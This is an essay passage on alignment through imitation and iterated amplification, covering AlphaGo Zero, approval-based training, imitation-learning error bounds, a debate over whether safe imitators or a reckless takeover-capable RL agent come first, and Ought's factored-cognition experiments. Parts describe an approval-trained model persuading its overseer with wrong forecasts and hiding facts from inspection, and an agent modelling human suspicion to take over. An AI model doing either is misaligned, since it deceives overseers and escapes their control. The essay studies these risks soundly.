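The network began with random moves. After three days of training, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a larger network for 40 days and rated it on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The network scored 3,055 on its own and 5,185 with search.

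Even after 29 million games of practice, the distilled network remained far weaker than the system it imitated. Without search, it still played about as well as the version of AlphaGo that used search to beat the European champion in 2015. If iterated amplification behaved similarly, the final model would be useful by itself, but anyone who needed the best possible answers would have to use the whole team.

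| | AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Fast model | Network that suggests moves | Model that answers questions |
| Slow system that improves on it | Search with 1,600 simulations | Person with several copies of the model |
| What the model learns to copy | The search's preferences among moves | The team's final answer |
| Source of the standard for success | The rules of Go | The person's judgement |

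The comparison fails in the last row. In Go, every simulated sequence of moves can in principle be played until someone wins, so the rules always provide a result that can be used to correct the program. Iterated amplification has no outside measure of whether an answer is good. Christiano and colleagues say the goal is only implicit in how the person divides the question and combines the results.

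In *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, AlexMennen (2018) argues that people usually judge a Go program on a single scale, without separating what it can do from whether it is trying to do the right thing. AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence that the loop can produce ability, but hardly any evidence about whether a model keeps its user's aims.

Christiano acknowledged this difference in 2017. He thought that using a Go-style search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not keep a model aligned with its user, but that letting the model "think longer" might, if it was already close to aligned when training began.

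### Imitating the team or seeking its approval

The distillation step doesn't have to use imitation. The team can instead rate the model's answers, and RL can train the model to get high ratings:

$$X_{n+1} = \arg\max_{X}\ \mathbb{E}_{A \sim X}\big[\text{rating of } A \text{ by } \text{Amplify}^H(X_n)\big].$$

Hubinger calls this approval-based amplification, and calls the version with copying imitative amplification. The approval-based version resembles Christiano's approval-directed agent, except that the overseer has helpers.

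A model trained to imitate the team misses good ideas that the team couldn't have produced, such as a transit route that takes a flash of insight to find. Hubinger says that imitative amplification would fail to compete with other methods on work that needs such insights. A model trained on the team's approval can propose the route, and it may also learn more from each question because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Hubinger doesn't think it's certain to learn more, because a strong language model that measures how close an answer comes to the team's could also provide detailed feedback.

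Hubinger finds that the approval-based version approaches, in the limit, a tree in which people alternate with models, rather than one made only of people. Each model is trained to get the approval of a person who relies on an earlier model, which was trained in the same way. To predict what this tree would do, researchers would have to understand how models trained for approval behave at every level. Hubinger considers it quite difficult to guarantee anything about such a tree.

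A model in this tree can also do well by producing a persuasive but mistaken forecast of passenger numbers. The developers can see that something is wrong if the mistake is discovered quickly, but if that takes years, approval may look better than imitation in the meantime without being better. Hubinger adds that the incentive to fool the person could make the model more likely to hide facts when she inspects it.

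He mentions one way to recover HCH, in which the person decides on her own answer before she sees the model's reply, then rates the reply by how close it is to hers. This removes the reward for persuasion, but also the reward for ideas she wouldn't have had.

Christiano has leaned towards approval. In 2016 he guessed that a tree based on maximising people's evaluations, unlike one based on prediction, could probably make full use of the underlying learning method. He later called maximising approval his preferred approach to distillation. The overseer's limits matter less inside the loop because the judge is a team that should be stronger than the model. In their joint paper, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei likewise expect many important applications to involve learning a reward from the team and maximising it. Iterated amplification is therefore an alternative to RL only when the model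 is trained to imitate the team.

### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the imitative form on five small computing problems. In each, the model receives a set of facts, such as a list of links between points, and must answer questions about it. The researchers replaced the person with a short program, also called $H$, that can divide each question but cannot solve it efficiently.

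| Task | Typical question | How $H$ divides it | Calls to $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | A rule sends each of 64 items to another. Where is this item after $k$ steps? | Take half the steps, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | Some of 64 variables depend on earlier ones. What is the value of this one? | Find the values of the two variables it depends on | 6,000 |
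| Union find | 64 points form separate trees, each with one labelled point. What is the label in this tree? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | 64 points have 128 one-way links. How far is it from here to there? | Find the next point on the way, ask for the distance from there, add one | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values add up to for all six-digit strings of 0s and 1s that fit this pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |

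Carrying out all these divisions is slow. A wildcard pattern with six blanks produces a tree of 127 questions, 64 of which just look up a value. The trained model has to answer the top question directly.

Even a program would be an expensive adviser if it had to stand in for a person on every training question, so the researchers trained a second model, $H'$, to imitate its decisions. Four processes ran at the same time:

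1. $H$ answered sampled questions with help from $X$, and the system recorded every sub-question and answer.
2. $H'$ learned from these records to predict what $H$ would ask or conclude.
3. $H'$ answered many more questions with help from $X$, and the system kept each question with its final answer.
4. $X$ learned to predict those final answers.

This makes training more continuous than the separate rounds in the 121-call example. At first $X$ answers at random, so only questions that need no help get good answers. Once $X$ learns those answers, it can help with slightly harder questions. $H'$ has to keep learning too, because the answers it receives from $X$ keep changing. To steady training, the researchers used an average of recent versions of $X$ as the helper instead of the latest one.

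They compared the results with supervised learning, in which the same kind of model trains on correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks and needed, at most, modestly more training steps. It used about twice as much computation per question because the system had to generate its own answers. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to $H$.

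This last comparison covers only expert effort. $X$ still trained on a vast number of answers, which $H'$ produced. Christiano and colleagues expect a similar reduction in expert effort on realistic tasks, because learning to divide a problem with help should be easier than learning to solve it alone. They also expect those tasks to need many more examples, and perhaps a high-quality language model to serve as $H'$.

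The experiment also showed how errors pass from one level to the next. A question one level deeper needs several correct sub-answers, so the team answered it slightly less accurately than the model answered questions one level down. If a question needs two sub-answers and each is right 99% of the time, both are right only about 98% of the time. The model was then slightly less accurate than the team it was copying. Accuracy still recovered as training went on, and the researchers could raise the difficulty each time the model predicted at least 85% of the answers in its training data.

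Some divisions in the experiment produced questions no smaller than the original. When $H$ needs the next point on a shortest path, it asks $X$ that same question. It then compares the suggestion with a second one, which may be a random neighbour of the starting point, checks that the links exist, and keeps whichever point is closer to the destination according to $X$. This improves on a guess much as a Go search does. $H$ can use facts about the links to detect a bad guess, but a question about transit policy often lacks such facts.

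The researchers said that their tasks provide no evidence about whether people can divide interesting real problems. They had also arranged the training questions so that every sub-question was reasonably likely to appear among them. For a real problem, the designer would have to find out which sub-questions people ask and train the model on those as well.

The experiment therefore shows that a model can be trained on a target that changes as the model improves, without correct answers to the full questions. OpenAI said in its announcement that it planned to use an actual person later and that this would bring complications. Four years after the announcement, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* (2022) reported that there had still been relatively little empirical work on proposals of this type.

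### Language models that distil their own reasoning

Developers can now apply a similar loop to language models. The step corresponding to amplification is having the model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which uses more computation. The model is then trained on the better results, which corresponds to distillation and teaches it to reach similar answers with less writing. The improved model does the long reasoning in the next round.

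Deep Cogito, a start-up that releases open models, says it trains them by "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", another name for Christiano's scheme. According to its chief executive's account in VentureBeat's *New open source AI company Deep Cogito releases first models*, the model uses extra computation to produce better solutions, and training then builds the improved reasoning into the model's parameters. He compared this to AlphaGo's practice against itself.

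Deep Cogito says in *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) that its largest model, with 671 billion parameters, matches or exceeds DeepSeek's v3 and R1 and approaches o3 and Claude 4 Opus, which were among the strongest closed models at the time. AI News' *Deep Cogito v2 open source AI hones its reasoning skills* adds that the model's chains of reasoning are 60% shorter than R1's. These are the company's claims about its own products. If they are accurate, they suggest that distillation can reduce the computation that reasoning takes, but they don't separate the effect of the loop from everything else that went into the models.

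Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* also presents the method as a safety measure, calling it a "promising alignment technique". It says the company has so far used only a fraction of the computation that developers usually spend on this stage of training. The benchmark results can't support the safety claim, because they measure ability.

The loop that VentureBeat describes replaces the person who coordinates the copies with extra computation. In Christiano's scheme, that person decides which sub-questions matter, which answers to believe and how to weigh considerations. Without her, the loop needs another way to judge whether a solution has improved. A program can check the answer to a math problem, just as the rules of Go determine the winner, but on a question about transit policy the model may have to rely on its own judgment of what a good answer looks like.

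This resembles Christiano's 2017 suggestion of letting a model think longer more than it resembles the 2018 experiment. He suggested that only for a model that was already nearly aligned, so the method can't make a model aligned by itself. The argument that the process approaches a tree of people doesn't apply either, because no person takes part in the process.

The difference would be smaller if people did little of the work in iterated amplification too. Christiano and colleagues expect a sophisticated model to take over jobs such as finding useful sub-questions, and Hubinger suggests letting the model replace the person for a fixed share of the questions, or whenever it is confident. But the model that replaces people learns from records of how they divided questions and judged the answers, and people keep supplying new records as the questions get harder. A model that only distils its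 own longer reasoning has no such records, so if its initial standard for a good answer is wrong, each round may make it better at producing answers that meet that wrong standard.

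## How much data and intelligence does imitation need?

Cohen's 2019 plan works only if careful developers can build good imitators of people before reckless ones build an RL agent that can take over the world. He and Dai argued at length in the comments under his post about whether the imitators or the RL agent would take less data and computing power.

### Cohen and Dai on the cost of copying people

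Cohen thought imitation and reinforcement learning were about equally hard. An RL agent needs a model of the world, including the people in it. An imitator needs a model of a household, but it also has to learn about the world because people act on what they know about it. The RL agent also has to plan, which takes a lot of computation when people are trying to stop the plan.

Cohen later put this in symbols, using two idealised learners. The imitator predicts sequences by weighing up every program that could have produced them, and the RL agent is built on the same kind of prediction. The imitator needs $h$ steps to learn to predict human behaviour well. The RL agent needs $h + d$, where $d$ is the number of steps it takes to learn whatever else it needs to take over. Cohen guessed that $d$ was much smaller than $h$, because he thought the bottleneck for both was modelling people, especially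 in politics and strategy.

Dai replied that an RL agent only needs to model people as well as its task requires. Cohen agreed that this makes RL far less demanding than imitation for chess, and somewhat less demanding for driving, where the main remaining difficulty is predicting people in rare situations. But he thought that to take over the world, an agent must predict how people would respond to its moves and what would make them suspicious. Dai granted this for the sake of argument, though he suspected that an AI could work out how to kill everyone without a very good model of human strategy. He added that a safe imitator must also get human values right, while a dangerous agent mainly needs to know that people would oppose its plans.

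Dai also argued that a safe imitator is a smaller target than human-level AI in general, and so needs more specific and more expensive data. He expected developers to make advanced AI by running a crude training method on lots of data until it produced a much better learner, which could then learn what it needed to know about people on its own. An imitator, he argued, would have to learn about people through the crude method. Cohen answered that the crude method could just as well produce a better predictor. Language models partly support Cohen's answer, since developers pretrain them on text from many people before fine-tuning them on chosen examples.

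Dai's third complaint was that imitation is wasteful, because an imitator gets a better score for predicting details of human behavior even when they have nothing to do with the task. For example, people make characteristic mistakes, and a picture may remind them of something and affect what they do next. An RL agent learns such details only if they help it earn reward. Dai thought this might be why RL agents had reached human level in multiplayer video games before imitators had.

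Cohen had two answers. The first was that game-playing agents usually train against copies of themselves, so they get a model of the other players with almost no extra work, which wouldn't happen in politics. He also expected a slightly inaccurate imitator to make most of its errors in the person's quirks, because the task largely determines what a person does. An imitator only has to predict a few people in the situations they will actually meet, while a planner has to predict the results of many plans it never carries out.

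Dai seems right about many dangerous abilities. Breaking into computers, for example, may require little understanding of people. Cohen's ordering seems to fit today's language models better, because developers pretrain them on human text before applying RL. But this also lets a reckless team start from the same pretrained model as a careful one. If $d$ is small, the reckless team has little left to do once good imitators exist.

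### Does a lead in computing power help?

Cohen's answer was that the careful team could have more computing power. Suppose it has $f$ times as much as the reckless team, and each step of learning costs the same in both projects. Measured in the reckless team's steps, the careful team finishes after $h/f$ and the reckless team after $h + d$. The ratio is

$$\frac{h+d}{h/f} = f\left(1 + \frac{d}{h}\right),$$

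which is always greater than $f$. Cohen had first said that the plan depended on $d$ being much smaller than $h$. When Dai asked why, he withdrew this and said that $d$ only had to be positive.

The algebra is correct, but it assumes that both teams need the same $h$. If the RL agent can manage with a coarse model of people that takes only $g$ steps to learn, the careful team finishes first only when

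$$f > \frac{h}{g+d}.$$

In an invented example with $h = 100$ and $d = 5$, the careful team has a twofold lead and both teams use equal models of people. The careful team finishes at 50 and the reckless team at 105. If the reckless team instead uses a coarse model that takes only 20 steps, it finishes at 25, and the careful team needs more than a fourfold lead to beat it.

The formula also treats computing power as the only scarce resource. Extra chips can give an RL agent more experience if it practises in a simulator or on problems that a program can check, but they don't produce more recordings of households for an imitator to learn from. So a lead in computing power helps an imitation project less than Cohen's formula suggests, unless the project already has all the human data it needs.

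### Predicting a person can be harder than being one

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that predicting human text doesn't become easy once a model reaches human-level ability. GPTs are OpenAI's family of language models.

One of his examples is a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. A person can easily write such a list by picking 53 and 61, multiplying them, and writing "3,233, 53, 61". A model reading from left to right gets 3,233 first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. With primes hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to do this on an ordinary computer, even though multiplying the primes to write the list is still easy.

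Much ordinary text has the same property. A paper's results section reports the outcome of an experiment, which even the researchers may not have been able to predict. A person can spend an hour writing a rap verse, but the model has to predict it word by word, with a fixed amount of computation for each word. Yudkowsky also imagines a person making up nonsense words and ending with "mongo". She can say anything she likes, but a mind that gave "mongo" a 20% chance in advance would need to know a great deal about her. Such a mind could imitate her convincingly, including her mistakes, and still be much smarter than she is.

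He concluded that the training task is harder than being a human, which he called "naked mathematical truth", and that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as people do. Several commenters agreed that training keeps rewarding better prediction past human ability, but objected to his comparison because a task's difficulty depends on how well it must be done. Predicting the whole internet almost perfectly is harder than living a human life, but people don't do everything in their lives perfectly either. One commenter added that for the question of whether GPTs think like people, it matters whether the tasks differ, but hardly matters which is harder.

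Yudkowsky's examples show that perfect prediction is extremely difficult, but a useful imitator doesn't have to be perfect. Cohen's households could still monitor computers even if their imitations failed to factor large numbers. The examples do support Dai's complaint about waste, since training rewards guessing "mongo" just as it rewards guessing the next line of a proof. The same commenter also thought that by 2024 the question no longer mattered in practice for language models, because developers had stopped training them only on human text.

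### Small errors in long tasks

Even an imitator that nearly always acts correctly can fail at a long task, because its actions change what it sees next. A program that labels photographs doesn't have this problem, since its labels don't affect which photograph comes next. If an automated car steers slightly wrong, it drifts towards the edge of the road. The demonstrator hardly ever drove there, so the data contain little about how to get back.

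Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors compound. Suppose the imitator makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, as measured in situations the demonstrator gets into, and the task has $T$ steps. In the worst case it never recovers from its first mistake. A mistake at step $t$ then ruins $T - t + 1$ steps, so the expected number of bad steps is at most

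$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2} \le T^2\varepsilon.$$

With $T = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the imitator is right 99.9% of the time, but how well it does overall depends on whether it can recover from its mistakes.

| After a mistake, the imitator | Expected bad steps out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Recovers at once | 1 |
| Needs five steps to recover | About 5 |
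| Never recovers | 368 |

The general bound, $T^2\varepsilon$, is 1,000 here, so it guarantees nothing. An imitator that never recovers from a mistake has a 63% chance of making one during the task. To reduce its expected number of bad steps to one, its developers would have to cut the error rate to about two in a million, 500 times lower.

The obvious remedy is to show the imitator how to recover. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a method called DAgger, which works in a loop:

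1. The imitator learns from the existing demonstrations.
2. It attempts the task itself.
3. The expert marks what she would have done in each situation it reached.
4. The developers add her answers to the data and train it again.

The imitator therefore learns from situations that its own mistakes lead to, as an RL agent does, although its feedback is still an action to copy and not a score. Let $\mu$ be the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Interactive training can then reduce the bound from about $T^2\varepsilon$ to about $\mu T\varepsilon$. If any mistake loses at most five steps, the bound in the example is 5. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, $\mu$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than before.

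DAgger needs an expert available throughout training and an environment where the imitator can make mistakes. In Ross and colleagues' tests, it did better than earlier methods on two difficult imitation problems and a standard sequence-labelling task.

### A less pessimistic analysis

For years, researchers took the quadratic bound as a reason to prefer interactive training. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra found that plain imitation can do much better than this bound if it uses the same logarithmic objective as language models.

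Earlier analyses asked how often the imitator gets a single step wrong, then multiplied by the damage a mistake can do. Foster and colleagues look at whole demonstrations. The log-probability of a demonstration is the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions, so maximising it fits the probabilities of entire sequences. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and her policy is one of a finite set $\Pi$ of candidates. After $n$ demonstrations, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the imitator's expected total reward falls short of hers by no more than

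$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward. The length of the task doesn't appear. With a million candidates, $R = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, about 3,060 demonstrations are enough to keep the shortfall below 0.05, whether the task has ten steps or a thousand.

This is consistent with the 368 bad steps, because an imitator with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ that never recovers does fail that badly. But if it departs from the expert somewhere in 63% of thousand-step tasks, a few thousand full demonstrations provide plenty of evidence that it is wrong, so training on longer demonstrations can reduce the error per step further.

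In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall didn't grow as the tasks got longer, and in the Atari game it shrank slightly. The experts it imitated were RL agents, not people. Text generation tests gave broadly similar but more complicated results.

The formula also relies on the imitator using the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If it had to learn a separate policy for each step, the set of candidate policies would grow with the task's length, so the formula's result would depend on length again.

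People are harder to imitate because their behavior varies. Foster and colleagues show that when the expert acts randomly and every step earns its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the task's length. In the worst case, being able to question the expert doesn't help. The growth becomes linear if no single action greatly affects the final result.

A more serious problem is the assumption that one of the candidates matches the expert exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens when none does. They measure the gap between two policies by a squared distance between the probabilities they assign to whole sequences. In some cases the best available model is at squared distance $\varepsilon^2$ from the expert (this $\varepsilon$ isn't the error rate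 per step), but training with the logarithmic objective picks a model at a squared distance of order $\varepsilon^2 H$, where $H$ is the sequence length. For a sequence of 1,000 tokens, if the best model's squared distance is 0.0001, the chosen model's can be roughly 0.1.

Changing the scoring rule doesn't fully solve this. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any objective that adds up separate scores for each token can amplify the error in proportion to $H$. The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this amplification, but the known method for extracting it is impractical. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that, for a simple class of models, no efficient algorithm can do much better, assuming a standard conjecture in cryptography.

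They list several situations in which a model can't match its demonstrator: the model may be too small, the demonstrator may have seen something the model can't see, or a powerful system may be distilled into a weaker one. Iterated amplification involves this kind of distillation in every round. The 121-call example is therefore optimistic in assuming exact copies, particularly if the answers are long.

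### Asking the person when the models disagree

DAgger and most of the theory assume that the imitator can restart the task many times. This works in a simulator, but a salesperson who loses a client by email can't start over with that client. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator for a world that never resets. It starts out knowing nothing about the demonstrator and, like Cohen's HSIFAUH, defers to her when it is unsure.

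As in the household proposal, the imitator weights candidate models by how well they have predicted the demonstrator, but it uses several of them instead of picking the best. It ranks them by weight and keeps model $n$ if

$$w(\pi_n) \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} w(\pi_m),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small number that the developers choose. A smaller $\alpha$ keeps more models. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any of these models gives. These lowest values usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator calls the demonstrator with the probability left over.

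For the customer with the missing hotel booking, suppose three models of the staff remain (invented numbers):

| Reply | Model A | Model B | Model C | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Another hotel | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Dispute | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| False confirmation | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Call the staff | | | | 0.11 |

The imitator never sends the false confirmation on its own here, because two plausible models rule it out, but it may still call an employee who sends it.

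Cohen and colleagues tried this on an invented travel agency with three clients. For each restaurant booking, an employee makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the place needs a Michelin star. The probability of "yes" is 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for each choice and client. With twelve such probabilities, there are $3^{12}$, or about 530,000, possible employees. A client quits if the recommendations clearly don't fit. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, no client quit, and the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average. This is roughly 4% of the actual requests, since most steps involve no client.

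They also proved that the probability of the true model ever dropping out of the set is at most $\alpha / w(\pi^d)$, where $w(\pi^d)$ is the model's initial weight. In the example, with $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, this bound is about five in a billion. If the true model stays in, the imitator's behaviour approaches the demonstrator's and calls for help become rarer. The reverse KL divergence between the two histories, which heavily penalizes actions the demonstrator would never take, grows more slowly than the number of steps.

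If an event would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, the paper gives an upper bound on its probability with the imitator in charge. This is the result most obviously relevant to safety, and it covers any event, however terrible, whereas earlier work assumed a limit on how bad things could get.

Unfortunately, the numbers in these proofs are enormous. Their limit on querying is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \theta_t^3\right] \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w(\pi^d)} + 12\right),$$

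where $\theta_t$ is the probability of calling the demonstrator at step $t$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions. For the travel agency, the right-hand side is about $2 \times 10^{50}$. The left-hand side can't exceed 32,768 even if the imitator calls at every step. With the same settings, the limit on bad events over 1,000 steps says something only about events that the demonstrator would cause with probability below about $e^{-6 \times 10^{18}}$. The algorithm did far better in the simulation than these limits require, but the proofs don't explain why and can't certify a practical system.

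Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds depend heavily on the true model's starting weight, and suggest watching the demonstrator for a while first. If half the weight is on models that confidently predict the wrong action, one observation nearly doubles the true model's weight. They also acknowledge that requiring the true model to be in the set is a weakness and often unrealistic. The developers must choose $\alpha$ well below the true model's starting weight, which they don't know. A neural network also doesn't provide a list of weighted models. Experiments that Cohen and colleagues cite have used a rougher version, training several networks and asking for help when they disagree enough.

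### What one example teaches

A demonstration contains far more information than a pass-or-fail reward, a comparison that the philosopher Toby Ord drew in 2025. If an attempt passes with probability $p$, learning the result provides on average

$$-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is never more than one bit, and it reaches one only when success and failure are equally likely.

| Chance of passing | Bits per attempt |
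|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 |

A demonstration provides information at every token. If the model gave each token a probability of 1/4, each one provides two bits, so a 500-token answer provides 1,000 bits. An RL agent could write an answer of the same length, or a much longer chain of reasoning, and get back a single bit for pass or fail. The difference grows with the length of the task, because a longer demonstration has more tokens but a longer attempt still gets one bit.

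This helps explain why developers start with imitation. An untrained model almost never passes a hard test, so its attempts give it almost no information. Once imitation has raised its success rate to near 50%, each attempt gives it much more information.

However, counting bits exaggerates the advantage of demonstrations. Many of the 1,000 bits describe the writer's choice of words, and some are as useless as "mongo". The one bit from a test records whether the answer works, which is usually what the developers care about. It also applies to the model's own behavior, including mistakes that no demonstrator would make. Once the test exists, getting another bit takes only computing time, while another demonstration needs a person to write it.

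### How much human data is there?

Imitation had a large supply of data from the start because people had already written so much. A person writing 1,000 tokens an hour, 2,000 hours a year, would need 16 million years to produce the 32 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek's V4 models, so no company could have commissioned them. In 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a wide margin of error. DeepSeek's 32 trillion would be about a tenth of that. Developers can train on the same text more than once, but they can't expect the stock to grow as fast as their computing budgets have.

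Most of this text is also unsuitable for the more ambitious proposals. A published proof leaves out the failed attempts, and a finished program doesn't show how the programmer found the bugs. Cohen wanted a record of everything his households saw and did at the keyboard, and Wyeth wanted brain recordings as well. People would have to agree to provide such data, and most of it would have to come from new work.

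Longer tasks may not require more demonstrations, but each demonstration costs more because the expert works for longer. Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour and the developers need the 3,060 demonstrations from the earlier calculation. If the task takes an hour, the demonstrations cost about $306,000. If it takes a month of 160 working hours, they cost about $49 million and take 255 years of work.

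Online imitation could reduce the cost of the expert's time by calling her only when the models disagree, and iterated amplification would reduce it by giving her smaller jobs. In the 2018 experiment, the task that needed the most expert effort took 24,000 calls to the program that stood in for a person. If each call took an expert one minute, the calls would take 400 hours and cost $40,000 at $100 an hour. A month-long task could be that cheap only if people could divide it into one-minute pieces.

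## Can hard problems be split into steps that people can do?

Iterated amplification can't make a model more capable unless hard thinking can be divided into small pieces, for example a month of expert work into one-minute steps. Researchers use the term "factored cognition" for the assumption that many people can solve a hard problem together when each does a small piece of the thinking and sees little of the whole.

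Christiano and colleagues give the example of identifying the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. The person at the top may never read the document. She asks her helpers about parts of it, they ask others about smaller parts, and eventually someone gets a question that depends on a few isolated facts.

The claim that hard problems can be split into steps that people can do is stronger than the claim that groups can do hard things. A group can always match its best member by giving her the whole job. Factored cognition doesn't allow this, so the questions and answers that people exchange must contain everything an expert would normally keep in her head. Amplification also needs the claim to hold for a very wide range of problems. Assembly lines show that some work divides well, but a tree of helpers fails if one essential sub-question is too hard for one person and nobody can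 see how to split it.

### What an ideal tree could solve

The theoretical case for factored cognition comes from the study of how much time and memory computers need to solve problems. Let $n$ be the length of the question. Suppose each person's work and the number of levels in the tree both grow no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. The tree can then answer exactly the questions in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than such a power, however long it takes. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei used this class in 2018 to describe what an ideal debate between two AI systems could settle, and similar reasoning applies to a tree of helpers.

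Hex, the board game from the expert iteration experiments, shows how this works. Suppose 30 cells are empty and the question is whether the player to move can force a win. The first person considers the 30 positions her possible moves would produce, and for each one asks a helper whether the opponent can force a win from there. If at least one helper answers no, her answer is yes. Each helper does the same with 29 further positions, and so on until the board is full. There are up to $30!$ sequences of moves, about $2.7 \times 10^{32}$, but each person only has to list the possible moves and look through at most 30 answers.

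The tree can't solve problems outside PSPACE because one computer could work through it one branch at a time, storing only the notes for the current branch and erasing them afterwards. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than the class of problems one person could solve alone in the same amount of time, though nobody has proved it.

This is an impressive result, but it assumes a lot. Every helper has to do their step without a mistake, and there must be as many helpers as the tree needs, even $10^{32}$. The question must also have an exact meaning, and somebody must already know how to divide it. The rules of Hex provide the division, but no rule divides the question of where a city should build its railway. Finally, a real model would have to reproduce the tree's answers with a practical amount of computation, and nobody expects that for the hardest problems in PSPACE. The theorem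 shows that small steps needn't limit what a tree can do, but it doesn't show whether people will find those steps.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

The nonprofit Ought set out to test this with people. In its relay programming game, players worked on a problem one after another, for about ten minutes each. Each player read the notes and code in a shared document and added to them for the next player. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that need a computer program.

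In an early proposal for the game, the player had to find the smallest cube for which exactly five arrangements of the digits are cubes. As a smaller example, the digits of 41,063,625, which is $345^3$, can be rearranged to make two other cubes. A program of a few lines can solve the puzzle by going through the cubes in order, sorting the digits of each, and counting how many share the same sorted digits. Most of the difficulty is in thinking of this method, and it isn't obvious how to divide that work among several people.

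Before anyone had played, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, predicted that the cubes puzzle would take more than 50 times as long by relay as it would take him alone, which would mean over 250 hours of work, or 1,500 players. He was more hopeful about a 45-minute problem, but thought the fifth player might well ignore the first four and work out the answer from the problem statement.

Something like this seems to have happened. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, relayed a participant's account that players spent their turns catching up and repeated one another's work. Eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the document and solve the whole problem in a single turn. The account is second-hand, and Wentworth wasn't sure how long the turns were.

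Some problems were easier to split. In the discussion under *solving math problems by relay*, a write-up of the game, a player recalled a puzzle about primes that clearly needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. Someone could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. The organiser had wanted to get a sense of how hard this kind of "collaborative crowdsourcing" is, but later thought the game allowed few conclusions about factored cognition.

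That caution seems right, because a relay is a poor model of amplification. In a relay, each player takes over a stranger's half-finished work and passes it on to another stranger, whereas the person at the top of a tree stays with the problem, chooses what to ask, and gets an answer back. The game does suggest that catching up can use most of a short turn, which would also be a problem in a tree when a sub-question needs a long explanation. Also, a puzzle that one player could finish in ten minutes doesn't test whether splitting up the work helps with problems too hard for one person.

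### Judging an argument from fragments

Ought next tested whether people could tell true claims about a film review from false ones without reading the review (*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, 2020). An expert read a review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert was at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false. Even if the claim was false, the expert then built the best case for it, arranged as a tree, with sub-claims supporting the main claim and quotations supporting each sub-claim. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

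Each judge saw one step on its own. Some estimated how likely the main claim was if all the sub-claims were true, and others estimated how likely one sub-claim was given its quotations. At least four people judged each step. Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed.

The analysis covered 2,722 judgments. For comparison, some judges saw the claim alone, and others saw the claim with quotations but no sub-claims.

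| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Separate steps, with sub-claims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

In the last row, 10 of the 11 claims that passed were true, but this overstates how well the judges did. Ought chose the rule for passing a step after seeing the data, separately for each row, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping over 80% of the accepted claims true. With a rule chosen this way, even the judges in the first row, who had no evidence, accepted no false claims. With a more ordinary rule for the last row, which passed a step if the 25th percentile of the judges' estimates was above 50%, accuracy fell to 59%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim.

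Ought concluded that the method could distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones, but that it was brittle because judges disagreed so much about the same step. The data didn't show whether adding sub-claims helped compared with using quotations alone.

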